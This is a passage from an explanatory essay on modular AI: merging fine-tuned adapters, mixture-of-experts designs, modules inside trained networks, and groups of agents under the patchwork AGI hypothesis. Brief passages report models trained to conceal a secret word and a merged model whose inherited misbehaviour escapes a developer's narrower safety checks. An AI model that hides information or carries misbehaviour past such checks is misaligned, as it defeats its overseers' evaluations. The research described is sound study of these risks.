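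One possible reason is that researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers. Why merging works also remains poorly understood, according to *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), so researchers have no settled theory to guide them.

### Two skills in one answer

A merged model that can do maths and write code is convenient even if it only keeps its parents' abilities, but merging would be more interesting if it produced abilities that neither parent had. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese.

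Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, tested this with GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school maths problems with very large numbers. A model does best on them by working out the method and then writing a short program to do the arithmetic. The team trained one Llama 7B adapter on maths and another on code, and combined their updates in each layer as

$$\Delta W=\alpha_1B_1A_1+\alpha_2B_2A_2$$

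A short extra training run, on about 5% of the data, learned the coefficients for each layer while the adapters stayed frozen.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Code adapter | 8.04% |
| Maths adapter | 14.18% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.11% |

The base model solved 5.91% of the problems. The code adapter solved 2.13 percentage points more than the base, and the maths adapter 8.27 points more. If neither adapter lost any problem that the base could solve, together they covered at most 5.91 + 2.13 + 8.27 = 16.31% of the problems. The merged model solved 21.11%, so merging let it solve at least 63 problems that neither adapter could solve. It even outperformed joint training.

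The improvement from merging may be fairly shallow, though. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) repeats the test with other adapters and counts the programs that wouldn't run. The maths adapter solved 11.75% of the problems and wrote 562 invalid programs, while the best merge solved 15.69% and wrote 201. Much of the gain could therefore come from writing valid programs for methods the model could already work out. Merging with TIES solved only 10.60%, less than the maths adapter alone. Prabhakar and colleagues also report that their jointly trained model sometimes failed to answer in code, which probably accounts for part of its lower score.

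Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, used tasks that a model is less likely to have seen before, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet and then multiplying that letter's character code. They taught each skill separately, with written-out reasoning, and never showed the models an example that needed both. They also tried a "composable" training format, which sometimes puts random letters before the reasoning so that the model gets used to continuing after an earlier step. The scores below are for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights.

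| Task | Base model with examples in the prompt | Merged | Trained on both skills | Merged, composable format | Trained on both, composable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, multiply | 2.0% | 70.4% | 3.6% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Join letters, next letter | 0.0% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 19.2% | 63.3% |
| Join letters, multiply | 21.3% | 77.0% | 72.1% | 75.4% | 74.3% |

Merging clearly combined the skills, and in the ordinary format it matched or beat joint training on two of the three tasks. The jointly trained model had both skills, but on the task where it scored 3.6%, none of its answers used the reasoning pattern of both. With the composable format, 98.9% of them did. This suggests that a model can have two skills without using one after the other, and that whether it does so can depend on details of the training format. But the composable format also lowered one merged model's score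 from 54.8% to 19.2%, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

#### What no merge could reach

Zhou and Rodolà found a case where merging failed. They studied *activation oracles*, adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One oracle was trained to classify that activity, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. None was trained on the test task, extracting a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task oracle got above 9.5%, and no merge of the two got above 12.6%.

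The explanation is partly geometric. A weighted merge can only produce changes of the form $\alpha\tau_1+\beta\tau_2$. If the two vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training would have produced (0.6, 0.5, 1), no choice of coefficients can supply the third entry. The best merge captures

$$\frac{0.6^2+0.5^2}{0.6^2+0.5^2+1^2}=\frac{0.61}{1.61}\approx38\%$$

of the squared length of the joint vector. The real figure for the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3 was 37%. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the missing part to the best possible merge, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing part alone scored zero.

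These results are consistent with those on GSM-Hard. A maths problem splits into two steps, and each adapter is trained for one of them. Extracting a secret word doesn't split into classifying and answering questions about instructions, so joint training seems to have taught something that neither task taught alone. If this is right, merging can chain or blend existing skills but will miss abilities that come from learning several things at once. That would make it harder to assemble a general intelligence from parts, since much of a large model's generality may come from the breadth of its training.

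Merging can also hide a problem. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed an adapter trained on such advice with 40% of a harmless one, the merged model kept 10% of the general misbehaviour but 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who checked only for general misbehaviour might think the merged model was safe. When the other adapter was trained on bad financial advice instead, an equal mix kept more than 90% of the general misbehaviour.

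### Separate experts and a router

Merging squeezes several models into the space of one. Developers can instead keep the trained parts side by side as the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In an ordinary MoE model, nobody decides in advance what each expert will learn. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX), which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers do:

1. They copy a base model several times and train each copy on one subject, such as maths or code.
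2. They put the copies' feed-forward networks into MoE layers as experts, and average the remaining weights, including attention.
3. They train the combined model on all the subjects together, which teaches the router where to send each token.

The last step requires someone to hold all the data, which rules out a hospital or publisher that can't share its own. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. Each data owner receives the same public model and builds a network with two experts, the frozen public one and a new one trained on the owner's data. Attention stays frozen as well. The new experts are trained separately, but each learns to work alongside the same public expert.

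The owners also train the router in pieces. Its matrix has one row $r_i$ per expert, which starts as an average summary of the owner's documents. For a token vector $x$, expert $i$ outscores the public expert if

$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

where $b_i$ is a negative correction, because an expert that has competed only with the public one would otherwise be chosen too often. To combine the experts, a developer stacks the rows. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its row and expert. In a version with eight experts, removing the one for news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

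The main comparison used a public model with 7 billion weights and three further experts, one each for maths, code and educational text. Each of these three was trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Maths expert, the best single expert | 42.5 |
| Weighted average of all the models' weights | 42.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One MoE trained on pooled data, with the same computation | 46.3 |
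| One MoE trained on all the pooled data, with twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the best jointly trained model's improvement over the public model. This result depended on training beside a shared partner, without which the average score fell to 38.8. A version of BTX whose final training used only public data scored 40.0, but BTX was designed for pooled data, so this restriction put it at a disadvantage.

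FlexOlmo also beat all its components in seven of the eight task groups, though by only 0.3 points in maths. In the eighth, coding, it scored 17.3, while the code expert alone scored 22.4. The seven wins suggest that the experts help each other, but they are weaker evidence of new skills than the two-skill tests, because a router could raise the average of a mixed benchmark just by sending each question to the right expert.

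#### Replacing one expert

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and improves through reinforcement learning. Its method, BAR, started from a finished 7-billion-weight chat model and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. Then only the router needed further training, on 5% of the instruction data.

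Averaged over seven categories, the original model scored 31.3, BTX 46.7 and BAR 49.1. Repeating the later training stages on all the data at once gave 50.5. BAR came close to that, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because BAR has five feed-forward networks in each layer and the original model had one. BAR also lost some conversational ability, with a chat score of 38.7 compared with 48.9 for the original model and 43.2 for the retrained one.

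The team could replace one expert without retraining the others. Swapping an old code expert for a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. This is the behaviour that programmers expect from a module, and it saves a lot of work when a model keeps acquiring new subjects. If every addition means retraining on all subjects so far, $n$ subjects cost

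$$1+2+\cdots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

units of training instead of $n$. For ten subjects that is 55 units against 10, though BAR's units are somewhat more expensive.

The experts are less independent than they appear from the swap. BAR normally runs all five at once. With four active it scored 48.2, but with only one active its maths score was 12.2, well below the original model's 23.6. A self-contained maths expert should have handled most maths problems alone. The router may also have been poor at choosing a single expert, because it was trained to blend several.

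### What the parts must have in common

A shared base model is necessary for most of these methods but may not be enough. Morrison and colleagues also averaged the weights of models trained separately from the same base model. When the training included a long stage on specialised text, the averaged model scored 6.5 and could hardly do anything. Without that stage, it scored 36.9. The long training had apparently made the models' weights too different to average well.

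Adding a component may also require changes to layers it shares with others. BAR's tool-use expert had to learn new tokens that mark the start of a tool call. It scored 20.3 on tool use when the shared layers that read and write tokens were frozen, and 46.4 when they were trained too. The developers then had to average those layers across experts, so the tool-use expert depended on layers partly shaped by the other experts' training.

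The base model makes a large difference. On the task of finding the next letter and multiplying, ordinary merging scored 70.4% with Qwen 2.5 but only 2.0% with the older Llama 2, although both have 7 billion weights. Larger models also seem to merge better, as Prateek Yadav and colleagues found in 2024 when they merged up to eight models at a time, with 1 to 64 billion weights each.

Merging generally gets harder with more parts. When Yin and colleagues combined three string skills instead of two, merging scored 61.3% and joint training scored 82.3%. Prabhakar and colleagues separately tested how well models handled changes in prompt layout, and every merging method did worse than joint training once there were three layouts to combine.

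Overlap between parts can also cause trouble. *LatentSkill* (2026) combined two adapters for an agent in a simulated household, one for examining objects and one for picking them up. Both contained the same general advice, so adding the adapters together counted that advice twice. The agent succeeded in 20 of 31 episodes, one fewer than with the examining adapter alone. When the shared advice was counted only once, it succeeded in 25. The sample is tiny, but the fault is easy to understand and could affect any two adapters with common training data.

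### Cutting finished networks into parts

Other researchers tried to get reusable parts by taking apart networks that already worked. Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan started with simple classifiers and divided each into one module per category. In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022), Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues did the same for recurrent networks by finding the units most active for each output. Putting a network's own modules back together lowered accuracy by 0.6% on average. Building new classifiers from modules lowered it by 2.38% compared with training from scratch, and replacing a module with one from another network lowered it by 7.16%.

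In *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) split image classifiers into modules, one for each category. For each module, their program learns which of the network's convolution kernels to keep and adds a small layer that outputs yes or no. Someone could then combine a "cat" module from one network with a "truck" module from another. Models built this way for new tasks were on average 2.46% less accurate than ones trained from scratch.

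On average, each module kept about 37% of the original kernels. Ten modules from a ten-category network would therefore contain 3.7 times as many kernels as the whole network. The same kernels must serve many categories, so the modules overlap rather than dividing the network cleanly. The modules were also very narrow. Recognising cats is very different from reasoning or planning, and nobody has a list of output categories for those abilities.

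### Models built like open-source software

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed building models the way people build open-source software. Companies typically release a model and later replace it with a new one trained from scratch, whereas open-source programs such as Linux improve through thousands of small contributions. Under Raffel's proposal, contributors would send small updates to a model, maintainers would test them and merge the good ones, and users could check version numbers to see which parts still worked together.

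The case for reusing and combining trained components is mainly economic. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, but many can afford to train an adapter, and at present most of what these adapters learn is never used in anyone else's model. FlexOlmo also argues that some useful data will never be available to a central developer.

Several pieces of the proposal now exist. LoRA makes updates small, and merging tools make them easy to combine. Public repositories hold many fine-tuned models, and *Model Merging* reports that hobbyists and other open-source developers often merge them without access to the data they were trained on. Shi and colleagues build on work that calls for developing models the way open-source software is developed.

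But no leading model is developed like Linux, with a community improving the same weights year after year. One obstacle is that the base model keeps changing. Programs often need only small repairs when a library they use is updated, but Morrison and colleagues have to retrain every expert when they upgrade the original model. Testing is another obstacle, because a maintainer who checks a contribution separately can't be sure how it will behave after merging, as Zhou and Rodolà's adapters showed. FlexOlmo also hasn't been tried with real contributors yet. One team trained all its experts with the same recipe, using public text as a stand-in for private data.

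## Do networks trained as a whole form modules of their own?

Developers can add experts and adapters to a base model, but the base model comes from one long training run. If that run already produces specialised parts, a general system could be modular without anyone assembling it. Qi and colleagues got overlapping modules when they split up image classifiers, but they had decided in advance to make one module per category. A network might have its own divisions that don't follow those categories.

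Nobody specifies interfaces for skills inside a trained network, so researchers look for functional modules and apply two tests. Removing a candidate part should harm one function and spare the others, and the network should use that same part wherever it needs the function. A network can pass the removal test and still fail the reuse test. Suppose one group of weights adds prices and another adds distances. Removing either group harms only one kind of sum, but the network has learned addition twice instead of using one general adder for both.

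### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, applied both tests to small networks. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights and then trained a *mask* on part of the task. The mask assigns each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove), and a penalty pushes each entry towards 0 unless its weight is needed. The weights that remain are the module for that part of the task. Inverting the mask removes those weights, which shows what the network can do without them.

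To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in the middle, so the networks had partly separated the operations.

To test reuse, they had networks compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. The calculation is the same, so one adder would be enough. These are the results for an LSTM:

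| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only those needed for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |

Guessing among 100 possible answers would be correct 1% of the time. The LSTM had learned two separate adders, and an ordinary feed-forward network did much the same.

Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same format as $a$ and $b$, then send the result to a different place. An ordinary network has to use the same kind of weights to move numbers and to transform them, and training rarely separates the two jobs. In their experiments, whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were.

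This affects how well a network handles new combinations. In the SCAN dataset, networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The team trained an LSTM and a Transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but never in a combination. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump", although the examples showed how "twice" works with other verbs. The networks had apparently stored particular combinations instead of one rule for "twice".

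### When designers supply empty modules

Designers can also build the modules in and let training decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* with artificial data made from known rules, so they knew the right division of labour. Suppose some examples follow the rule $x_1+x_2$ and others $x_1-x_2$, and a network has two modules. Ideally, each module learns one rule. But one module might learn both while the other goes unused, a failure called *collapse*, or each might learn a bit of both.

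One study compared monolithic networks, modular networks that had to learn which module should handle which rule, and modular networks that were given the correct assignment. The networks given the correct assignment did best, especially when there were many rules. Those that had to learn it usually ended up with a worse division. A modular design can therefore help, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find the right modules.

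Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers raise the same issue in language models, because developers usually leave the division of labour among the experts to training. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI checked which experts their model Mixtral used for different kinds of text. They found no obvious difference between biology and philosophy papers. The selection seemed to depend more on the form of the text than on its subject. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent each line.

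Experts in larger models may respond more to meaning. In 2025, Matthew Olson and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 words with several senses and concluded that its router was more sensitive to meaning than those of earlier models. This sensitivity still falls far short of having one expert for biology and another for planning.

### Is language separate from thought?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) uses neuroscience to argue for larger divisions. It distinguishes *formal* competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

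Formal and functional competence can be separate in humans. Some people with global aphasia have lost almost all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic or play chess. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond to sentences respond much less to arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues thought the language models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence but were unreliable at functional competence. They concluded that a model good at both would need separate mechanisms for them, either built in by designers or developed during training.

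*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the evidence from patients doesn't show that the abilities are separate in a typical brain. It adds that language may influence thought in ways that the reasoning tests used with aphasia patients don't measure. For instance, if someone learned arithmetic through language and can still do it after a stroke causes aphasia, that doesn't show that arithmetic can develop without language.

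Researchers can run the removal test directly in a language model. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The team included Evelina Fedorenko, who also worked on the paper with Mahowald.

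Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". The team scored every neuron in the feed-forward networks, meaning every entry of the widened vector, as

$$\left(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{alternative}}\right)\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's value and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.5. Its score is 1. A neuron with the same two values but a gradient of zero scores nothing, because it distinguishes the nouns without affecting the verb.

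The team then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Two sets of 1,000 neurons would then share about 229 within a domain and 58 across domains. Sets of that size chosen at random would share only about one, so the domains are far from independent, like the rooms in Simon's building, where some heat always passes through the walls.

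In the removal test, the team disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did another. To do this, they replaced the neurons' values with those from the alternative version of the prompt.

| Neurons disrupted | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
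| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall averages were 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning strongly influences the 25.9% figure because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the figure would be about 19%. The evidence is weakest for a social module, since disrupting the neurons for one social task did fairly little harm to the other social tasks.

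The results for language fit what Mahowald and colleagues predicted. When Han and colleagues disrupted language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. When they disrupted physical-reasoning neurons, the models reached wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could lead them to use the same neurons even without any reasoning. The team ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Shared vocabulary therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt layout, which may increase their overlap.

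Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. Brains might specialise to save energy, but training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons. Han and colleagues think the models specialise because using separate neurons stops different calculations from interfering with each other, and does the same for the learning of different skills. This is plausible, but brains and language models aren't fully independent cases, because the models learned from human writing, in which code, sums and stories about people mostly appear in different places.

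The study also provides some evidence of reuse, because sums written in digits and sums written in words used many of the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, didn't share weights even between identical sums. One likely reason for the difference is that every task in a language model uses the same token vectors and output layer, which encourages sharing. But two tasks can use the same neuron with different weights leading into it, so shared neurons don't prove that the model is doing the same calculation in both cases.

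### A shared workspace inside Claude

Several parts of a network can use the same result only if it is in a format they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something like this shared format. They took the idea from *global workspace theory*, which says that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

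Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds out which words a model is disposed to say, now or later. Residual connections give each token a running vector, to which every layer adds its output. The team measured how a small change in this vector $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final layer's vectors at that position and later ones. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

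$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts picks out the vector's general tendency to make the model say a word, rather than its effect in a single prompt. Each word corresponds to a direction in the running vector, and Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of these directions the *J-space*. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

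One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

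Another experiment tested whether different operations read the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 operations of this kind, the swap put the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model therefore uses a shared format for some kinds of concept, but the test didn't show that it does so for all of them.

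Other parts of the running vector also carry information about the same concepts, so the team tested whether the J-space had a special role. They split the representation of each hidden intermediate concept, such as "spider", into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which contained most of the variation, worked on 28%. That fell to 6% when the team prevented the J-space from changing in response.

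Some abilities don't depend on the J-space. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the passage's language, and it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

A broader removal test gave similar results. Deleting the ten strongest word directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

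A workspace like this could partly solve the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues identified, because the same calculation can read its input from one place, wherever that input came from. It also resembles the common pool of information that Barrett proposed in reply to Fodor. But Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of clearly encapsulated parts. They also take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

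They also describe the lens as approximate. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it splits "prompt injection" in two and may miss other concepts completely. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, though the website Neuronpedia shows the lens applied to open models.

### Specialists made on purpose

If training produces only rough divisions, developers can try to sharpen them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) turned the layers of a pretrained language model into four expert modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They trained the experts on a small set of examples sorted by domain, then the router, and finally the whole model on a large general dataset. Unlike FlexOlmo's experts, these were not trained separately by different owners.

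Removing one expert mainly harmed performance in that expert's domain. The model AlKhamissi and colleagues built did at least as well as comparable models on reasoning benchmarks, so specialisation didn't reduce its general ability on these tests. Removing an irrelevant expert, such as the social one for maths problems, could improve the score. That gain calls for some caution because, on two of the benchmarks, the project's published comparison uses the best score among the full model and versions with one expert removed, which can never be lower than the full model's score.

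The team also borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain areas. The language test picked out units in the language expert, and a test based on demanding mental tasks mostly picked out the logic expert. The test for reasoning about other minds didn't pick out the social expert, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to the small number of test examples. Han and colleagues' weak result for social reasoning suggests another possible explanation, that social reasoning isn't a single skill in these models.

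### Skills that can't be cut out cleanly

Even if a skill depends on a small group of neurons, other skills may depend on the same neurons. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the first neuron erases the first concept and removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two. Deleting the second neuron leaves the first concept intact but damages the other two.

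Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to extract a specialist from a general model by keeping one skill and pruning the parts it didn't need. They found that skills often weren't confined to a set of components that could be removed or kept as a unit. So they experimented with extra training that concentrates the wanted skill in fewer components while the model unlearns other skills. An emergent module may therefore need further training before anyone can use it as a separate part.

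Training a specialist from scratch can be difficult as well. Michaud and colleagues studied this with artificial problems about *parity*, whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For example, 1011 has three ones and 0100 has one, so both are odd, but together they have four, which is even. A network that can already find the parity of each half only has to learn to combine the two answers, while one trained only on the combined problem has to learn to find the parities and combine them at the same time.

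In their experiments, networks sometimes needed training on a broad range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because the simpler problems prepared them for the harder ones. Similarly, Zhou and Rodolà's jointly trained adapter learned something that neither single-task adapter had. Real skills may not depend on each other as strictly as parity problems do. But if skills such as proving theorems or diagnosing diseases work this way, developers might need a fairly general model before they could make good specialist parts.

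## Can several models together be more general than each alone?

Even if good specialists have to start from a fairly general model, developers can still combine whole models. One model can send another a question in ordinary text, so the two don't need a common base model, which merging weights usually requires.

Most of this work uses *agents*, which are models that work in repeated steps. At each step, an agent chooses an action, such as running a web search or a piece of code, and uses the result to choose the next one. An agent's *harness* is the code that runs these steps and manages the model's prompts, memory and tools. Many groups of agents also have an *orchestrator*, a program or model that divides a task among them.

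A group of models can cover more subjects than any one of them by passing each question to the model that is best at it. The group might also solve problems that no single model can solve, but only if the models' work fits together.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, views advanced AI as a collection of services rather than the usual single mind pursuing goals. A *service* is a system that performs a task people use AI for, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. As developers automate more tasks, the services together cover more of what people can do. Drexler expects them to approach full coverage, at a superhuman level, without any single system that does everything.

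The most important services develop new services. Suppose nobody has a service for reading nineteenth-century land registers. A development service could collect scanned pages, train a model to read them, test it on pages that historians have already transcribed and make it available to others. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could increasingly automate it. AI could then improve through many separate systems rather than one agent that rewrites itself.

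One objection is that integrating services takes a lot of work. A company with separate services for reading contracts, forecasting demand and scheduling deliveries has to make their outputs fit together. If the contract reader leaves out a clause about delivery dates, the scheduler can't take it into account. Drexler's reply is that a unified agent would need similar functions and would only organise them differently. This is true, but the amount of work could still differ, because training adjusts both sides of every connection inside a network, while somebody has to decide what information two separate services exchange.

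Another objection is that the market will favour unified agents. In a 2016 essay, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because they can act without waiting for a person and can choose which data to learn from. Drexler answers that AI is valuable for the services it delivers, and that a general agent offers no compelling extra value. His model still includes agents, as one kind of product that provides services.

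Drexler also thinks his model is compatible with training one network on a whole task, the approach that won in most of Sutton's examples of the bitter lesson. Developers could train each service this way and then combine the services into broader capabilities.

Since 2019, developers have moved further towards unified models than Drexler's account suggests, and one language model now covers many subjects. Drexler anticipated part of this. He held that a service with a narrow task can draw on broad knowledge of the world, as when a system translates a text better because it knows about the subject. A translation service and a programming service could therefore be the same model with different instructions. If so, Drexler's account still describes how people use AI, but the generality comes from the shared model rather than from combining services.

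### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general capability may first appear in a group of agents that are not general individually. Someone might design such a group, but the researchers are more concerned with groups that nobody planned, in which agents from many developers use or buy each other's skills.

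For example, several agents could produce a financial report together. Agent A coordinates the work and has agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse trends, and A writes the summary. The agents differ in their tools and harnesses as well as in their models. A harness designed for one field often makes an agent better in that field and worse elsewhere, so developers can create specialists without intending to.

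Specialists can also be cheaper. Suppose a general model costs $1 per document and a specialist costs 5 cents. A company with 10,000 documents could give them all to the specialist and then send the 1,000 hardest to the general model. It would pay $1,500 instead of $10,000. Saving money is a good reason to use a group of models, but it doesn't show that the group can do anything its best member can't.

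Agents also need a way to find and talk to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared protocols may matter as much as better agents. They mention the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Without a shared protocol, 100 agents might need a separate connection for each of their 4,950 pairs. With one, each agent needs a single connection. A protocol guarantees that messages arrive in a readable form, but they may still lack information the recipient needs.

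Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could build up gradually as agents add skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. They also point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would make their aims less likely to conflict. However, copies have the same weaknesses, and the hypothesis depends on agents having complementary strengths.

#### The three-hour premise

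Part of the case for the hypothesis is that individual agents still have large gaps. Tomašev and colleagues write that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

This premise is out of date for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which could bring GPT-5 just below three hours but would leave Opus 4.5 above four. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

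Most existing models may still have time horizons below three hours, since many are old or small. But the hypothesis is about what reaches general capability first, so the best single models are the relevant comparison. Their longer horizons make it less likely that a group of limited agents will reach it first, though they don't rule it out, because a model can be good at long software tasks and still be poor at other things.

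#### The proposed test

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by whether its members together routinely solve tasks that none can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to count as general.

A group that only sends each question to the right specialist would fail this test, however many subjects it covered, because each question needs only one member to answer it. The group in the financial example might pass, but perhaps only because its designers gave search to one agent and code execution to another. One agent with all the tools might have written the same report.

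Extra attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and a checker can recognise correct answers. If five agents each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.7^5\approx83\%$$

One agent that tries five times has the same chance of success as five copies of it that each try once. To show that working as a group helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same tools and total computation as the group.

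*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. That route starts after AI has reached human level, so success on it wouldn't support the patchwork hypothesis.

### Groups and single agents on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the most systematic comparison so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of group, with the same prompts and tools:

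- In an independent group, agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, agents debate with each other until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates for a single agent and for the best of the four groups on each benchmark.

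| Task | One agent | Best group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

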